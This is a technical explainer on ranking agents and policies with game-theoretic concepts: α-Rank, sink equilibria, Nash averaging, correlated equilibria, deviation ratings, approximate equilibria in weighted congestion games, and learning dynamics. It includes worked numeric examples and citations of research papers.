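Yan and colleagues argue that best responses fit the way agents train. When several agents learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms lose their guarantees. Training one agent at a time, as their search method does, avoids this problem and leads to best responses. α-Rank instead tries policies at random and may keep any improvement.

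The difference can affect which programs score well. Suppose a fourth Go program beats the value-network version 55 percent of the time and loses to the other two. Zen does better against the value-network version, so the fourth program is never a best response and scores zero under the metrics of Yan and colleagues. α-Rank gives it 10 percent, raises the policy-network version to 40 percent, and leaves Zen with 30 percent and the value-network version with 20 percent. A developer who always trained to the optimum would never use the fourth program, so the best-response graph seems the better guide here.

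α-Rank does better with the program described earlier that wins 55 percent of its games against every rival. It gives that program a score of 100 percent, while the metrics rank it no higher than the programs in the cycle.

The choice between best responses and better responses should depend on how the players change. Best responses suit agents that train against fixed opponents until they reach the optimum. Better responses suit agents that stop training earlier, or a population in which any improvement may spread.

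### Recent uses

α-Rank is still in use. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) used it to rank combinations of playing styles in general-sum games that unfold over time. In one of its examples, a single profile took the whole score once α was large enough. Outside AI, *From Competition to Centralization* (2024) applied it to auctions in which companies compete to assemble blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

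The largest recent example is *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* by Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), who used language models to write new search algorithms and compared them with 15 established ones on more than 400 games. They ran α-Rank separately on each game, because programs may beat one another in a cycle, and then treated each game's ranking as a ballot in an election. Only the order of the α-Rank scores affects a ballot, not the gaps between them. The new algorithms ranked above PUCT, the search method used in AlphaZero, in 70 percent of 360 computer-generated games.

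Simpler ratings are still used. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the leaderboard of Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle that ranks language models on ten games. The leaderboard uses a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a single strength γ and puts the chance that model *i* beats model *j* at γ*ᵢ*/(γ*ᵢ* + γ*ⱼ*), so it can't represent a cycle. Like ResponseGraphUCB, the platform schedules more games for pairs whose order is uncertain, which cut the number of games by 61.7 percent. Marc Lanctot, a co-author of the original α-Rank paper, worked on both this leaderboard and the comparison of search algorithms.

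## What do mixed, correlated and approximate equilibria offer instead?

Sink scores and α-Rank describe where players spend their time if they never settle. An evaluator can instead still require a stable outcome but relax another part of the definition of a pure equilibrium. The players may randomise separately, follow a shared random signal, or ignore small gains. Someone who controls the game can also change its costs so that a pure equilibrium exists.

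### Randomising in the three-resource example

In the version of the example with weights 1 and 2, if player 2 chooses {*b*} with probability *q*, player 1's expected cost is *q* + 7(1 − *q*) = 7 − 6*q* for {*a*} and 9*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 4*q* for {*b*, *c*}. These are equal at *q* = 1/5. If player 1 chooses {*a*} with probability *p*, player 2's expected cost is 9 − *p* for {*b*} and 11 − 4*p* for {*a*, *c*}, which are equal at *p* = 2/3. The only mixed equilibrium therefore has *p* = 2/3 and *q* = 1/5.

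| Profile | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Share of time in the cycle | Probability in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ({*a*}, {*b*}) | 1 | 8 | 1/4 | 2/15 |
| ({*a*}, {*a*, *c*}) | 7 | 7 | 1/4 | 8/15 |
| ({*b*, *c*}, {*a*, *c*}) | 5 | 11 | 1/4 | 4/15 |
| ({*b*, *c*}, {*b*}) | 9 | 9 | 1/4 | 1/15 |

In the mixed equilibrium, player 1's average cost is 5.8 and player 2's is 8.33. Around the best-response cycle, the averages are 5.5 and 8.75. Randomising is therefore slightly worse for player 1 and slightly better for player 2, and both outcomes are far from the best profile for the pair, ({*a*}, {*b*}).

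The mixed equilibrium gives an evaluator a stable standard that exists in every finite game. However, it can't be used to rank player 1's two strategies, because both have an expected cost of 5.8.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues used the mixed equilibrium to create Nash averaging, a rating method for two-player zero-sum games. A policy's rating is its average payoff against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mixture. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability most evenly.

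Each of the three Go programs compared earlier wins half its games against their equilibrium mixture, so all three have a rating of 0.5. A program that won 20 percent of its games against each of them would have a rating of 0.2.

Nash averaging handles two cases that caused problems for other methods. If the evaluator adds an exact copy of the value-network version, the equilibrium divides that program's share between the two copies, and every rating stays at 0.5. Under α-Rank, adding the copy moved Zen into first place. If the evaluator adds a program that wins 55 percent of its games against every rival, the equilibrium consists of that program alone. Its rating is 0.5, and the others fall to 0.45. The sink metrics ranked it no higher than the old cycle.

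Even so, a tiny error in the measured win rate between two programs can greatly change the rating of a third. If Zen's win rate against the value-network version were 0.501, the three programs would still form a cycle, and all would have a rating of 0.5. If it were 0.499, the value-network version would beat both rivals and make up the whole equilibrium, and the policy-network version's rating would drop to 0.3.

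Nash averaging also depends on the game being zero-sum. In such games, all equilibria give a player the same payoff. In general-sum games, equilibria are harder to find, and different ones can produce opposite ratings. Consider the person who prefers the opera in the battle of the sexes:

| Equilibrium | Rating of the opera | Rating of the movies |
|---|---|---|
| Both go to the opera | 3 | 0 |
| Both go to the movies | 0 | 2 |
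| Both randomise | 1.2 | 1.2 |

An evaluator would have to choose an equilibrium before rating anything. Marris and colleagues note that rules for this exist, such as following a particular path of approximate equilibria to its limit. But it is hard to find a rule that chooses consistently when someone adds a copy of a strategy.

### Mixtures in training

Mixed equilibria also help produce new policies. In the double oracle method, each player repeatedly trains a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture over the policies found so far. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) generalise this by training against any chosen distribution over the other players' policies.

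Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. The best response is paper, so paper is added. In the game with rock and paper, in equilibrium both players always play paper, so the next policy added is scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy does better against that mixture, so training stops instead of returning to rock.

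Yan and colleagues note that double oracle converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but that convergence is very hard to guarantee with several players and general-sum payoffs. The designer also has to measure each new policy against the old ones and recompute the mixture in every round.

### Coordinating the players

In a mixed equilibrium, the players randomise independently, but they can coordinate if they see a shared signal, such as a traffic light. In the battle of the sexes, two people could toss one coin to decide whether they both go to the opera or both go to the movies. Each would get 2.5 on average, compared with 1.2 in the mixed equilibrium.

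A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over pure profiles such that no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy, while the others continued to follow the distribution. If *P*(*s*) is the probability of profile *s*, the condition for every player *i* and every fixed strategy *t* is

the sum of *P*(*s*) × (*i*'s cost in *s*) ≤ the sum of *P*(*s*) × (*i*'s cost in *s* after switching to *t*).

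Every mixed equilibrium meets this condition, so a coarse correlated equilibrium always exists.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to follow the signal before they see it. Suppose a signal tells both players in rock-paper-scissors to play the same move, chosen at random from the three. If both follow it, they always draw. A player who committed to rock instead would win, lose and draw equally often, and the same holds for paper and scissors, so nobody gains by committing. But a player told to play rock knows that the opponent has the same instruction, and would rather play paper. A correlated equilibrium rules this out by requiring that players want to follow each instruction after they see it.

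In the three-resource example, a shared signal doesn't help. Let *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* be the probabilities of the four profiles, in the order of the table above. There are four commitments to consider:

- If player 1 commits to {*a*}, the cost rises by 2 in the third profile and falls by 8 in the fourth. This is no improvement if 2*y* ≥ 8*z*.
- If player 1 commits to {*b*, *c*}, the cost rises by 8 in the first profile and falls by 2 in the second, so we need 8*w* ≥ 2*x*.
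- If player 2 commits to {*b*}, the cost rises by 1 in the second profile and falls by 2 in the third, so we need *x* ≥ 2*y*.
- If player 2 commits to {*a*, *c*}, the cost falls by 1 in the first profile and rises by 2 in the fourth, so we need 2*z* ≥ *w*.

Together these give *x* ≤ 4*w* ≤ 8*z* ≤ 2*y* ≤ *x*. The chain begins and ends with *x*, so all its terms are equal. Since the probabilities add up to 1, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* must be 2/15, 8/15, 4/15 and 1/15, respectively. The only coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore the mixed equilibrium.

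Spending equal time on the four profiles, as players do in the best-response cycle, fails the test. Player 2 uses each strategy half the time, so player 1 would pay (1 + 7)/2 = 4 instead of 5.5 by always choosing {*a*}. Player 2 would pay 8.5 instead of 8.75 by always choosing {*b*}.

### Sinks and coarse correlated equilibria

In the three-resource example, the sink and the coarse correlated equilibrium contain the same four profiles, though in different proportions. Yan and colleagues constructed a game with three strategies per player to prove that the two needn't contain the same profiles. In the version below, each player can show heads, show tails or play safe. The column player wins if the coins match, and the row player wins if they don't. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

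| | Safe | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 0.75 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Tails** | 1, 0.75 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Safe** | 0, 0 | 0.75, 0 | 0.75, 0 |

The four profiles in which both players show a coin form the only sink. The losing player can always win by turning over their coin, which is better than the 0.75 from playing safe.

But no coarse correlated equilibrium uses only these four profiles. Exactly one player wins in each of them, so the players' average payoffs add up to 1. In an equilibrium, each player would have to average at least 0.75, because they could get that much by committing to play safe, and the two averages would then add up to at least 1.5.

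Both players do better at an equilibrium outside the sink. The column player always plays safe and the row player tosses a fair coin, which gives them payoffs of 1 and 0.75. In the best-response cycle, they average only 0.5 each. Best responses lead away from this equilibrium because they are computed as if the column player could see the row player's coin and match it.

An evaluator therefore can't use a method for finding coarse correlated equilibria to find sinks, or vice versa. Yan and colleagues note that pure equilibria fit both concepts. Otherwise, the choice between the two concepts depends on whether players respond to each other's current policies or only to how often the others use each policy.

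### Deviation ratings

For a given payoff table, coarse correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Their conditions are linear in the probabilities of the profiles, so linear programming can find one, even with many players and general-sum payoffs. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium aren't linear because each player must randomise independently, which makes the probability of a profile the product of the players' individual probabilities.

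There may be many coarse correlated equilibria, so an evaluator still needs a way to choose. Marris and colleagues avoid choosing the equilibrium itself. For each strategy, they compute the deviation gain, which is how much a player's average payoff would change if they committed to that strategy. Their method has three steps:

1. Find a distribution over profiles that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
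2. Fix the gains that can't be made any smaller. These are the ratings of the corresponding strategies.
3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until every strategy has a rating.

Several distributions may remain, but they all give the same ratings. No rating is above zero, because in a coarse correlated equilibrium no player gains by always using one strategy. A rating of −1 means that a player would lose 1 on average by always using that strategy instead of following the equilibrium.

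In the battle of the sexes, the method selects the fair coin toss. The person who prefers the opera averages 2.5. Always going to the opera would give 1.5 and always going to the movies would give 1, so the opera is rated −1 and the movies −1.5. The other person's ratings are the same with the two places reversed. The method gives a single set of ratings, whereas the payoff against a Nash equilibrium depended on which equilibrium the evaluator chose.

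Marris and colleagues prove that adding a copy of a strategy leaves every deviation rating unchanged. Adding a mixture of existing strategies also leaves their ratings unchanged, and the mixture's rating is the average of their ratings, weighted by how often it plays each one. If one strategy does at least as well as another whatever the other players do, its rating is at least as high. In two-player zero-sum games, deviation ratings differ from Nash averaging ratings only by a constant, so they can also jump when a small error creates or removes a cycle.

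Deviation ratings often produce ties. All four strategies in the three-resource example are rated zero, because each player is indifferent between their two strategies in the only coarse correlated equilibrium. The paper also considers a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes and a penalty when both players choose the same thing. Ranking by average payoff puts rock first, but adding many strategies similar to paper can move scissors to the top. Deviation ratings give all the strategies the same score both before and after the addition.

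**Rating language models.** Marris and colleagues tested the method on August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 types of task. They used a game with three players. Two players each choose a model, and each gets their model's score minus the other's. The third chooses a task and gets the size of the difference between the two scores, and so prefers tasks that separate the models. In a zero-sum game between a model player and a task player, the task player would choose whatever was hardest for the models, and the ratings would largely ignore the other tasks.

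GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Each was strong on a different kind of task, such as generating code for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and summarising for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Elo ratings and simple averages, which gave nearly identical results, separated these models according to how many tasks of each kind the benchmark happened to include.

The tie is reasonable if the evaluator doesn't know which tasks matter. A company that mainly needs code would learn more from the scores on coding tasks, because deviation ratings weight tasks according to the equilibrium, not the company's needs.

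**Using ratings to improve policies.** In another experiment, Marris and colleagues started with eight random policies for each player. They repeatedly rated the policies and replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. They then measured how much players could gain in the full game by leaving a coarse correlated equilibrium of the surviving policies. In a zero-sum game, this gain fell whether they selected policies by average payoff or by deviation rating. In a general-sum game, it fell only with deviation ratings. Average payoffs were similar under both methods, so the advantage of deviation ratings was greater stability rather than higher payoffs.

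Deviation ratings need the full payoff table, and their linear program has one unknown for each profile. As with α-Rank, the size of the problem therefore grows exponentially with the number of players. An evaluator who wants to deploy the equilibrium, not just compute ratings from it, also needs a way to send all the players a shared signal.

### Tolerating small gains

If players ignore small savings, a pure profile may be stable enough. An α-approximate pure equilibrium is a pure profile in which no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of α. With α = 1, it is an ordinary pure equilibrium.

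In the three-resource example, player 2 can cut its cost from 8 to 7 by leaving ({*a*}, {*b*}), and player 1 has no reason to leave, so that profile is an approximate equilibrium for any α of at least 8/7, or about 1.143. In the most stable profile of the routing network of Goemans and colleagues, player 2 can cut its cost from 75 to 74, so an α of 1.014 is enough.

An approximate equilibrium is a definite profile, so an evaluator can run it and measure the result. It is also less sensitive to payoff errors if the tolerance is larger than the likely error. But the evaluator has to choose the tolerance, and a larger one admits more profiles. If α is 1.25 in the three-resource example, ({*b*, *c*}, {*a*, *c*}) also qualifies, although both players do worse there than in ({*a*}, {*b*}).

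A ratio only makes sense if a cost of zero has a real meaning. If every strategy took an extra 10 minutes, player 2 could at best go from 18 minutes to 17 at ({*a*}, {*b*}), and the profile would appear more stable even though the saving was still one minute. For win rates, limiting the difference is more natural. If both players in the Go meta-game choose the value-network version, neither can raise their win rate by more than 0.1. In every other pure profile, at least one player can gain 0.2 or more.

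### How much tolerance congestion games need

Researchers have worked out how large α must be to guarantee that a weighted congestion game has an approximate pure equilibrium. The standard case has delays that are polynomials of degree at most *d* with nonnegative coefficients.

*On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies* (Caragiannis and Fanelli, 2019) proves that α = *d* is always enough, and that smaller values suffice when *d* is 2, 3 or 4. *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2020) constructs games with no α-approximate equilibrium for α below certain values.

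| Degree *d* | An equilibrium always exists if α is at least | Some games have none if α is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1.333 | 1.054 |
| 3 | 1.785 | 1.107 |
| 4 | 2.326 | 1.153 |
| Large *d* | *d* | about √*d*/(2 ln *d*) |

The exact thresholds lie between the two columns. Hansknecht, Klimm and Skopalik had already found the values for degrees 2 to 4 in 2014.

For *d* = 2, the construction has two players and four resources, like the earlier game with delays *x*² and 4.5*x*. Two resources have delay *x* and two have delay β*x*². In every profile, the players share exactly one resource. Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.3 and β = 0.582. When the players share a resource with quadratic delay, the heavier player's cost is 1.98, and that player can reduce it to 1.88 by switching. They then share a resource with linear delay. The lighter player's cost is now 1.35, and that player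 can reduce it to 1.28 by switching, after which they again share a resource with quadratic delay. Each switch cuts the switching player's cost by a factor of about 1.054.

For large *d*, Christodoulou and colleagues use one heavy player and many light ones. If all the light players avoid the heavy player's main resource, each of them shares a smaller resource with the heavy player, and the combined delay makes the heavy player want to leave. If any light player shares the main resource with the heavy player, that light player wants to leave. Games that need a large α must have many players, because any game with *n* players has an *n*-approximate equilibrium if delays never fall as load grows. Two-player games, for example, never need an α above 2. This guarantee is nearly the best possible when delays can otherwise be any functions, since some *n*-player games need an α of order *n*/ln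 *n*.

*A Unifying Approximate Potential for Weighted Congestion Games* (Giannakopoulos and Poças, 2022) studies congestion games whose delays rise more and more slowly, such as √*x*. An α of 1.5 is always enough for these games, however many players there are.

### Approximate potentials

The guarantees come from functions that behave like a potential when a player makes a large enough saving. For a resource with delay *x*², Caragiannis and Fanelli's function cubes the total weight of the resource's users, adds twice the sum of the cubes of their individual weights, and divides the result by 3.

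Suppose a player of weight *w* joins users whose total weight is *r* times as large. The player's weight times their delay is then *w*³(1 + *r*)², while the function rises by *w*³(1 + *r* + *r*²). The ratio between these is

(1 + *r*)² / (1 + *r* + *r*²) = 1 + *r*/(1 + *r* + *r*²).

This ratio is 1 if the resource was empty and reaches its maximum of 4/3 when *r* = 1. The function therefore equals the player's weighted delay or understates it by a factor of at most 4/3.

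When a player switches, the function falls by at least three quarters of the weighted delay on the resources they leave and rises by at most the weighted delay on the resources they join. So it must fall if the switch cuts the player's cost by more than a factor of 4/3. Players who switch only for improvements this large can't cycle, so they stop at a 4/3-approximate equilibrium. The same game can also include linear delays, because the corresponding function for them is exact.

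In *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2018), Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues describe the different approach behind their first general guarantee, from 2011. They replaced the real delays with substitutes that give the game a potential. For *d* = 2, each substitute delay is between one and two times the real delay, so a pure equilibrium of the substitute game is a 2-approximate equilibrium of the real one. For general *d*, this method gives a factor of *d*!, which is 24 for *d* = 4, compared with 2.326 from the newer function.

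The guarantee improves if each player makes up only a small share of the traffic. Suppose every delay is proportional to the fourth power of load, and the other users of a resource together have at least 40 times a player's own weight. Caragiannis and Fanelli's result then gives an α of e^0.1, or about 1.105. A small tolerance may therefore be enough for heavily used roads, even though some games with fourth-power delays need an α of at least 1.153.

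### Finding a good approximate equilibrium

Players can reach an approximate equilibrium by making only large improvements, but this may take a long time. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *ρ/(1-ε)-approximate pure Nash equilibria algorithms for weighted congestion games and their runtimes*, gave a method based on best responses for games in which the heaviest player has at most *W* times the weight of the lightest. It finds an equilibrium with α just above

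2*W*(*d* + 1) / (2*W* + *d* + 1).

With quadratic delays and *W* = 2, this is 12/7, or about 1.71, which is weaker than the 4/3 guaranteed to exist. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of players if the degree, the range of weights and the range of coefficients in the delays are fixed.

If α is too small to guarantee an equilibrium, deciding whether a particular game has one is NP-complete. Christodoulou and colleagues proved this by building logic circuits out of players with equal weights. Each gate has a player who chooses between a resource that represents 0 and one that represents 1, and the players for the gate's two inputs use the same resources. The resource for 1 has delay *x*^*d*, and the resource for 0 has delay 3^(*d*/2) × *x*^*d*. If both inputs are 1, a gate player who also chose 1 would face a load of 3 and a delay of 3^*d*, so choosing 0 gives a lower delay. If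 either input is 0, choosing 1 gives a lower delay. In both cases, the correct choice lowers the delay by a factor of nearly 3^(*d*/2), so players follow the circuit even if they ignore fairly large reductions in delay.

The same circuits show that, even if all players have equal weights, it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an approximate equilibrium in which a given player's cost is below some limit. An evaluator may therefore know that an approximate equilibrium exists but be unable to tell whether there is a good one.

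The total cost of an outcome is the sum of the players' delays, each multiplied by the player's weight. Caragiannis and Fanelli proved that for any α between *d* and *d* + 1, some α-approximate equilibrium has a total cost of at most (*d* + 1)/α times the lowest possible. With quadratic delays (*d* = 2), there is always a 2-approximate equilibrium with a total cost of at most 1.5 times the lowest possible, and the lowest-cost outcome is itself a 3-approximate equilibrium.

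Requiring an exact equilibrium can lead to a much higher total cost than tolerating some incentive to switch. In *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games*, Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2018) constructed games with a single equilibrium whose total cost exceeds the optimum by a factor that grows exponentially with *d*. Mixed and correlated equilibria don't lower the total cost in these games, because repeatedly eliminating strictly worse strategies leaves each player with only one. If the players have equal weights, the best equilibrium has a total cost of at most *d* + 1 times the optimum.

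### Changing how players share costs

A designer may be able to restore a pure equilibrium by charging players differently. In a weighted congestion game, all users of a resource face the same delay per unit of weight, so they share its total cost in proportion to their weights. Kollias and Roughgarden, in *Restoring Pure Equilibria to Weighted Congestion Games*, replace this rule with one based on the Shapley value. Each user's share is the amount their arrival adds to the resource's total cost, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

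For example, suppose both players in the three-resource example use *a*. The load is 3 and the delay is 7, so the total cost is 21. Player 1 would add 1 to the total by arriving first and 21 − 12 = 9 by arriving second, so Player 1's share is the average, 5. Player 2's share is the other 16. Under the proportional rule, their shares would be 7 and 14.

The table gives both players' payments under the new rule. Φ is the new potential function.

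| Profile | Player 1 pays | Player 2 pays | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ({*a*}, {*b*}) | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| ({*a*}, {*a*, *c*}) | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| ({*b*, *c*}, {*a*, *c*}) | 7.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| ({*b*, *c*}, {*b*}) | 5.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Player 1 now always does better by choosing {*a*}, and player 2 then pays 16 either way. The first two profiles are therefore pure equilibria.

We calculate Φ by adding the players to each resource one at a time and summing what each would pay if only the players added so far were using it. For *a*, this gives 1 + 16 = 17 if player 1 comes first and 12 + 5 = 17 if player 2 does. Rosenthal's sum failed with unequal players because it depended on this order. Kollias and Roughgarden prove that with Shapley payments the sum is the same in any order, so we can treat any player who switches as the last to arrive. Φ then changes by exactly as much as that player's cost,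 so best responses always lead to a pure equilibrium.

If delays are affine, Shapley payments are the same as proportional ones, which is another reason those games always have a pure equilibrium. For other delays, the new rule raises the total cost of the worst possible equilibrium. The table shows how large the total cost can be as a multiple of the optimum. The proportional figures cover only games that have a pure equilibrium.

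| Degree of the delays | Proportional payments | Shapley payments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 47.8 | 101.6 |
| 4 | 277 | 1,118 |

This remedy suits someone who designs the environment, such as a network operator who can set prices or an engineer who chooses the rewards for a team of agents. It doesn't help an evaluator judging policies in an existing game, because the equilibrium belongs to the new game. Drivers can't exchange minutes of delay, so the operator would also need tolls and rebates that drivers value as much as the time they lose.

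The result is better when users split a fixed bill, such as the cost of building a link. In these games, proportional payments guarantee a pure equilibrium for two players but not for three. Kollias and Roughgarden restore the guarantee with a weighted form of the Shapley value, in which the first player in a random order pays the bill and heavier players are more likely to come first. Players with weights 1, 2 and 1 then pay expected shares of 7/30, 16/30 and 7/30, instead of the proportional 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. For *k* players whose weights differ by at most a constant factor, the total cost of the best equilibrium is at most of order log *k* times the optimum. With proportional payments, it can be of order *k* times the optimum, even in games that have a pure equilibrium.

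## Do learning agents end up where these concepts say they will?

Learning agents often end up where these concepts say they will, but not always. No simple learning rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, although some rules succeed in almost all large random games with three or more players. In games without a pure equilibrium, learners often cycle within a sink equilibrium. But they leave some sinks, and even when they stay in one, they may not divide their time as the sink scores assume.

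### Why no simple rule always reaches a pure equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, studied players who know only their own payoffs, remember only the latest profile, and follow a fixed rule, which may involve chance. Best responding is one such rule. They proved that no such rule is sure to lead to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

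A player who is already best responding can't tell whether the others are best responding too. If they are, the current profile may be the game's only pure equilibrium, and moving away would prevent play from settling there. A rule that always succeeds must therefore keep a best-responding player in place.

Hart and Mas-Colell then constructed a game in which players who stay put for this reason never reach the equilibrium. Three players sit in a circle, and each chooses A, B or C:

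- If nobody chooses C, each player gets 4 for differing from their left neighbour and nothing for matching.
- If one player chooses C, that player gets 1. The other two get 3 each if they differ and 2 each if they match.
- If two players choose C, everyone gets nothing.
- If all three choose C, each gets 6. This is the only pure equilibrium.

Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 start with A, B and A, and player 3 is player 1's left neighbour. Only player 1 could do better, so only player 1 may move. If player 1 switches to B, player 2 becomes the only one who may move and faces the same choice. If player 1 switches to C, the other two get 3 each and would get less by switching, so player 1 is again the only one who may move. At most one player is ever at C, so play never reaches the equilibrium.

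A simple rule works in two-player games without ties. Players who are best responding keep their strategy, and the others pick any strategy at random. A rule that uses the last two profiles instead of one works in every game. Each player repeats their strategy if the last two profiles were identical and they are best responding, and otherwise picks at random.

This second rule is close to blind search. If two players have ten strategies each and there is one pure equilibrium, they need about 10,000 rounds on average to play it twice in a row. Ten players in the same setup would need about 10²⁰ rounds.

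*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, an earlier paper by the same authors, reached a similar conclusion about Nash equilibria in general. If no player's behaviour depends on the others' payoffs, play isn't guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium, even when there is only one.

### Most large games are easier

Johnston and colleagues call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and best responses can lead to every pure equilibrium from every profile that isn't one. They found that, among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected approaches 100 percent with two players, 1.3 percent with three and 0.002 percent with four as the number of strategies per player grows. As the number of players grows, the share falls to zero however many strategies they have.

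In a connected game, players are sure to reach a pure equilibrium if each tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to keep their strategy or switch to a best response. This rule meets Hart and Mas-Colell's restrictions, so their theorem describes the worst case, not the typical one.

Tracing the arrows of the best-response graph backwards from a pure equilibrium shows why the number of players matters so much. Suppose there are *n* players with *k* strategies each, and *k* is large. Changing one player's strategy gives *k* − 1 other profiles, all with an arrow to the equilibrium. Most of them have no incoming arrows. But at each one, each of the other *n* − 1 players has a 1/*k* chance of already playing a best response, in which case *k* − 1 further profiles have arrows to it. Each group of *k* − 1 profiles therefore leads back to *n* − 1 new groups on average.

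The groups grow like a family tree. With two players, each group has one successor on average, and a random tree of this kind always dies out, so only a small part of the game leads to the equilibrium. With three players, the average is two, and the tree dies out with probability 0.203. The equilibrium is cut off from most of the game only if the tree dies out for all three players' switches, which has probability 0.203³, or 0.8 percent. Since a large game has one pure equilibrium on average, about 0.8 percent of all games have one that is cut off, or 1.3 percent of the games that have a pure equilibrium.

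In large random two-player games that have a pure equilibrium, players almost always reach one if they switch to any action that improves their payoff (better responses), but almost never if they always switch to the best action available (best responses). Karelas and colleagues cite a proof of this by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza.

Collevecchio and colleagues studied games with many players, two strategies each, and payoffs that may tie. They proved that random best responses almost always reach a pure equilibrium before entering a larger sink. The same is true of a random walk that ignores payoffs until it hits an equilibrium. The result therefore depends more on how many equilibria these games have than on how the players learn.

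These results concern games with random payoffs, so they are weaker evidence about meta-games.

### The order of moves and the number of steps

Whether players reach an equilibrium can depend on the order in which they move. Suppose three players each choose X or Y, and profitable switches lead around the cycle XXX, YXX, YYX, YYY, XYY, XXY and back to XXX. The profile XYX is a pure equilibrium, and players can reach it with one profitable switch from XXX, YYX or XYY.

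If the players take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, starting with player 1 at XXX, they never reach the equilibrium. Player 2 could reach it from XXX, but at XXX it is always player 1's turn. The same problem arises at the other two profiles. If the player who moves is chosen at random each time, the players will eventually leave the cycle.

According to Karelas and colleagues, Heinrich and colleagues found that players who move in a fixed order rarely reach a pure equilibrium in large two-player games, even if one exists. In Heinrich and colleagues' simulations of games with three or more players and many strategies, players who moved in a random order reached a pure equilibrium in essentially every game that had one.

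In congestion games with equal players, improving switches made in any order eventually lead to a pure Nash equilibrium, but this may take exponentially many switches. If training stops earlier, the final profile may not be an equilibrium.

### Learning by gradual adjustment

Many learning algorithms shift probability gradually towards better strategies instead of jumping to a best response. The standard model of this is the replicator dynamic. If a player uses strategy *s* with probability *x*(*s*), then

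rate of change of *x*(*s*) = *x*(*s*) × (payoff of *s* − the player's average payoff),

where both payoffs are averages over what the other players are currently doing. A strategy that earns more than the player's average gains probability, and one that earns less loses it.

The replicator dynamic is the limit, for very small steps, of the multiplicative weights algorithm, which repeatedly multiplies each strategy's probability by a factor that increases with its payoff. It belongs to the "follow the regularized leader" family described earlier. The model is idealised because it assumes players know the exact average payoff of every strategy, including those they hardly use. A program that learns from sampled matches has only noisy estimates of these payoffs.

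*Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, by Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, cites an earlier result that this dynamic almost always leads to a pure equilibrium in congestion games with equal players and randomly chosen delays.

The inspection game and the three-resource example have no pure equilibrium. The players' probabilities circle the mixed equilibrium without getting closer to it, but their averages over time approach it. In the long run, no fixed strategy would have earned a player more on average, so the shares of time spent at the profiles form a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the three-resource example, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is the mixed equilibrium, so, unlike in the best-response cycle, the players don't divide their time equally between the profiles.

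### Sinks and attractors

An attractor is a set of mixed profiles that play approaches from every nearby starting point, and that contains no smaller set with the same property. Attractors are closely related to the preference graph, which has an arrow for every switch that doesn't make the switching player worse off. Below, "sink" means a sink of this graph unless otherwise stated.

If all players but one have settled on a strategy and the remaining player mixes two, the replicator dynamic moves that player's probability towards the better one. An attractor that contains the start of an arrow must therefore contain its end. Biggar and Shames used this kind of reasoning to prove that every attractor contains at least one sink, so a game has only finitely many attractors.

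They also conjectured that every attractor consists of exactly one sink and its span, the set of all mixed profiles that give positive probability only to profiles in that sink. If the conjecture were true, an evaluator could find every long-run outcome of this kind of learning from the preference graph alone.

### Three-player matching pennies

A game described earlier fits the conjecture well. Three players in a circle each get 1 for showing heads or 9 for showing tails, but nothing if they match their left neighbour. The only sink is the cycle of six profiles in which they don't all show the same side.

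Kleinberg and colleagues asked whether gradual learners also end up in this cycle. If *x* is a player's probability of showing heads and *y* is their left neighbour's, then *x* changes at the rate

*x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 10*y*).

The player therefore shows heads more often if the neighbour shows heads with probability less than 1/10. In the only Nash equilibrium, all three probabilities are 1/10. If the players start with equal probabilities, the probabilities stay equal and approach 1/10. If they start with unequal probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, they approach the cycle.

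Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the players' total payoff rises whenever it is at or below its equilibrium level of 2.7, except at the equilibrium itself. Once the total is above 2.7, the product of *x*⁹(1 − *x*) over the three players falls towards zero, so at least one player comes close to always showing the same side. They used these results to prove that play approaches the six-profile cycle. The total payoff approaches 10, the highest possible in this game and almost four times its equilibrium level.

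In this game, each player's payoff depends on only one other player. *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2021) studies games of this type and gives conditions under which "follow the regularized leader" rules achieve an average total payoff at least as high as that of a Nash equilibrium.

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* proves that whenever a sink is a single cycle, its span is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. It also gives a test, based on fictitious play, for cycles that aren't sinks. In fictitious play, each player best responds to the record of the others' past play.

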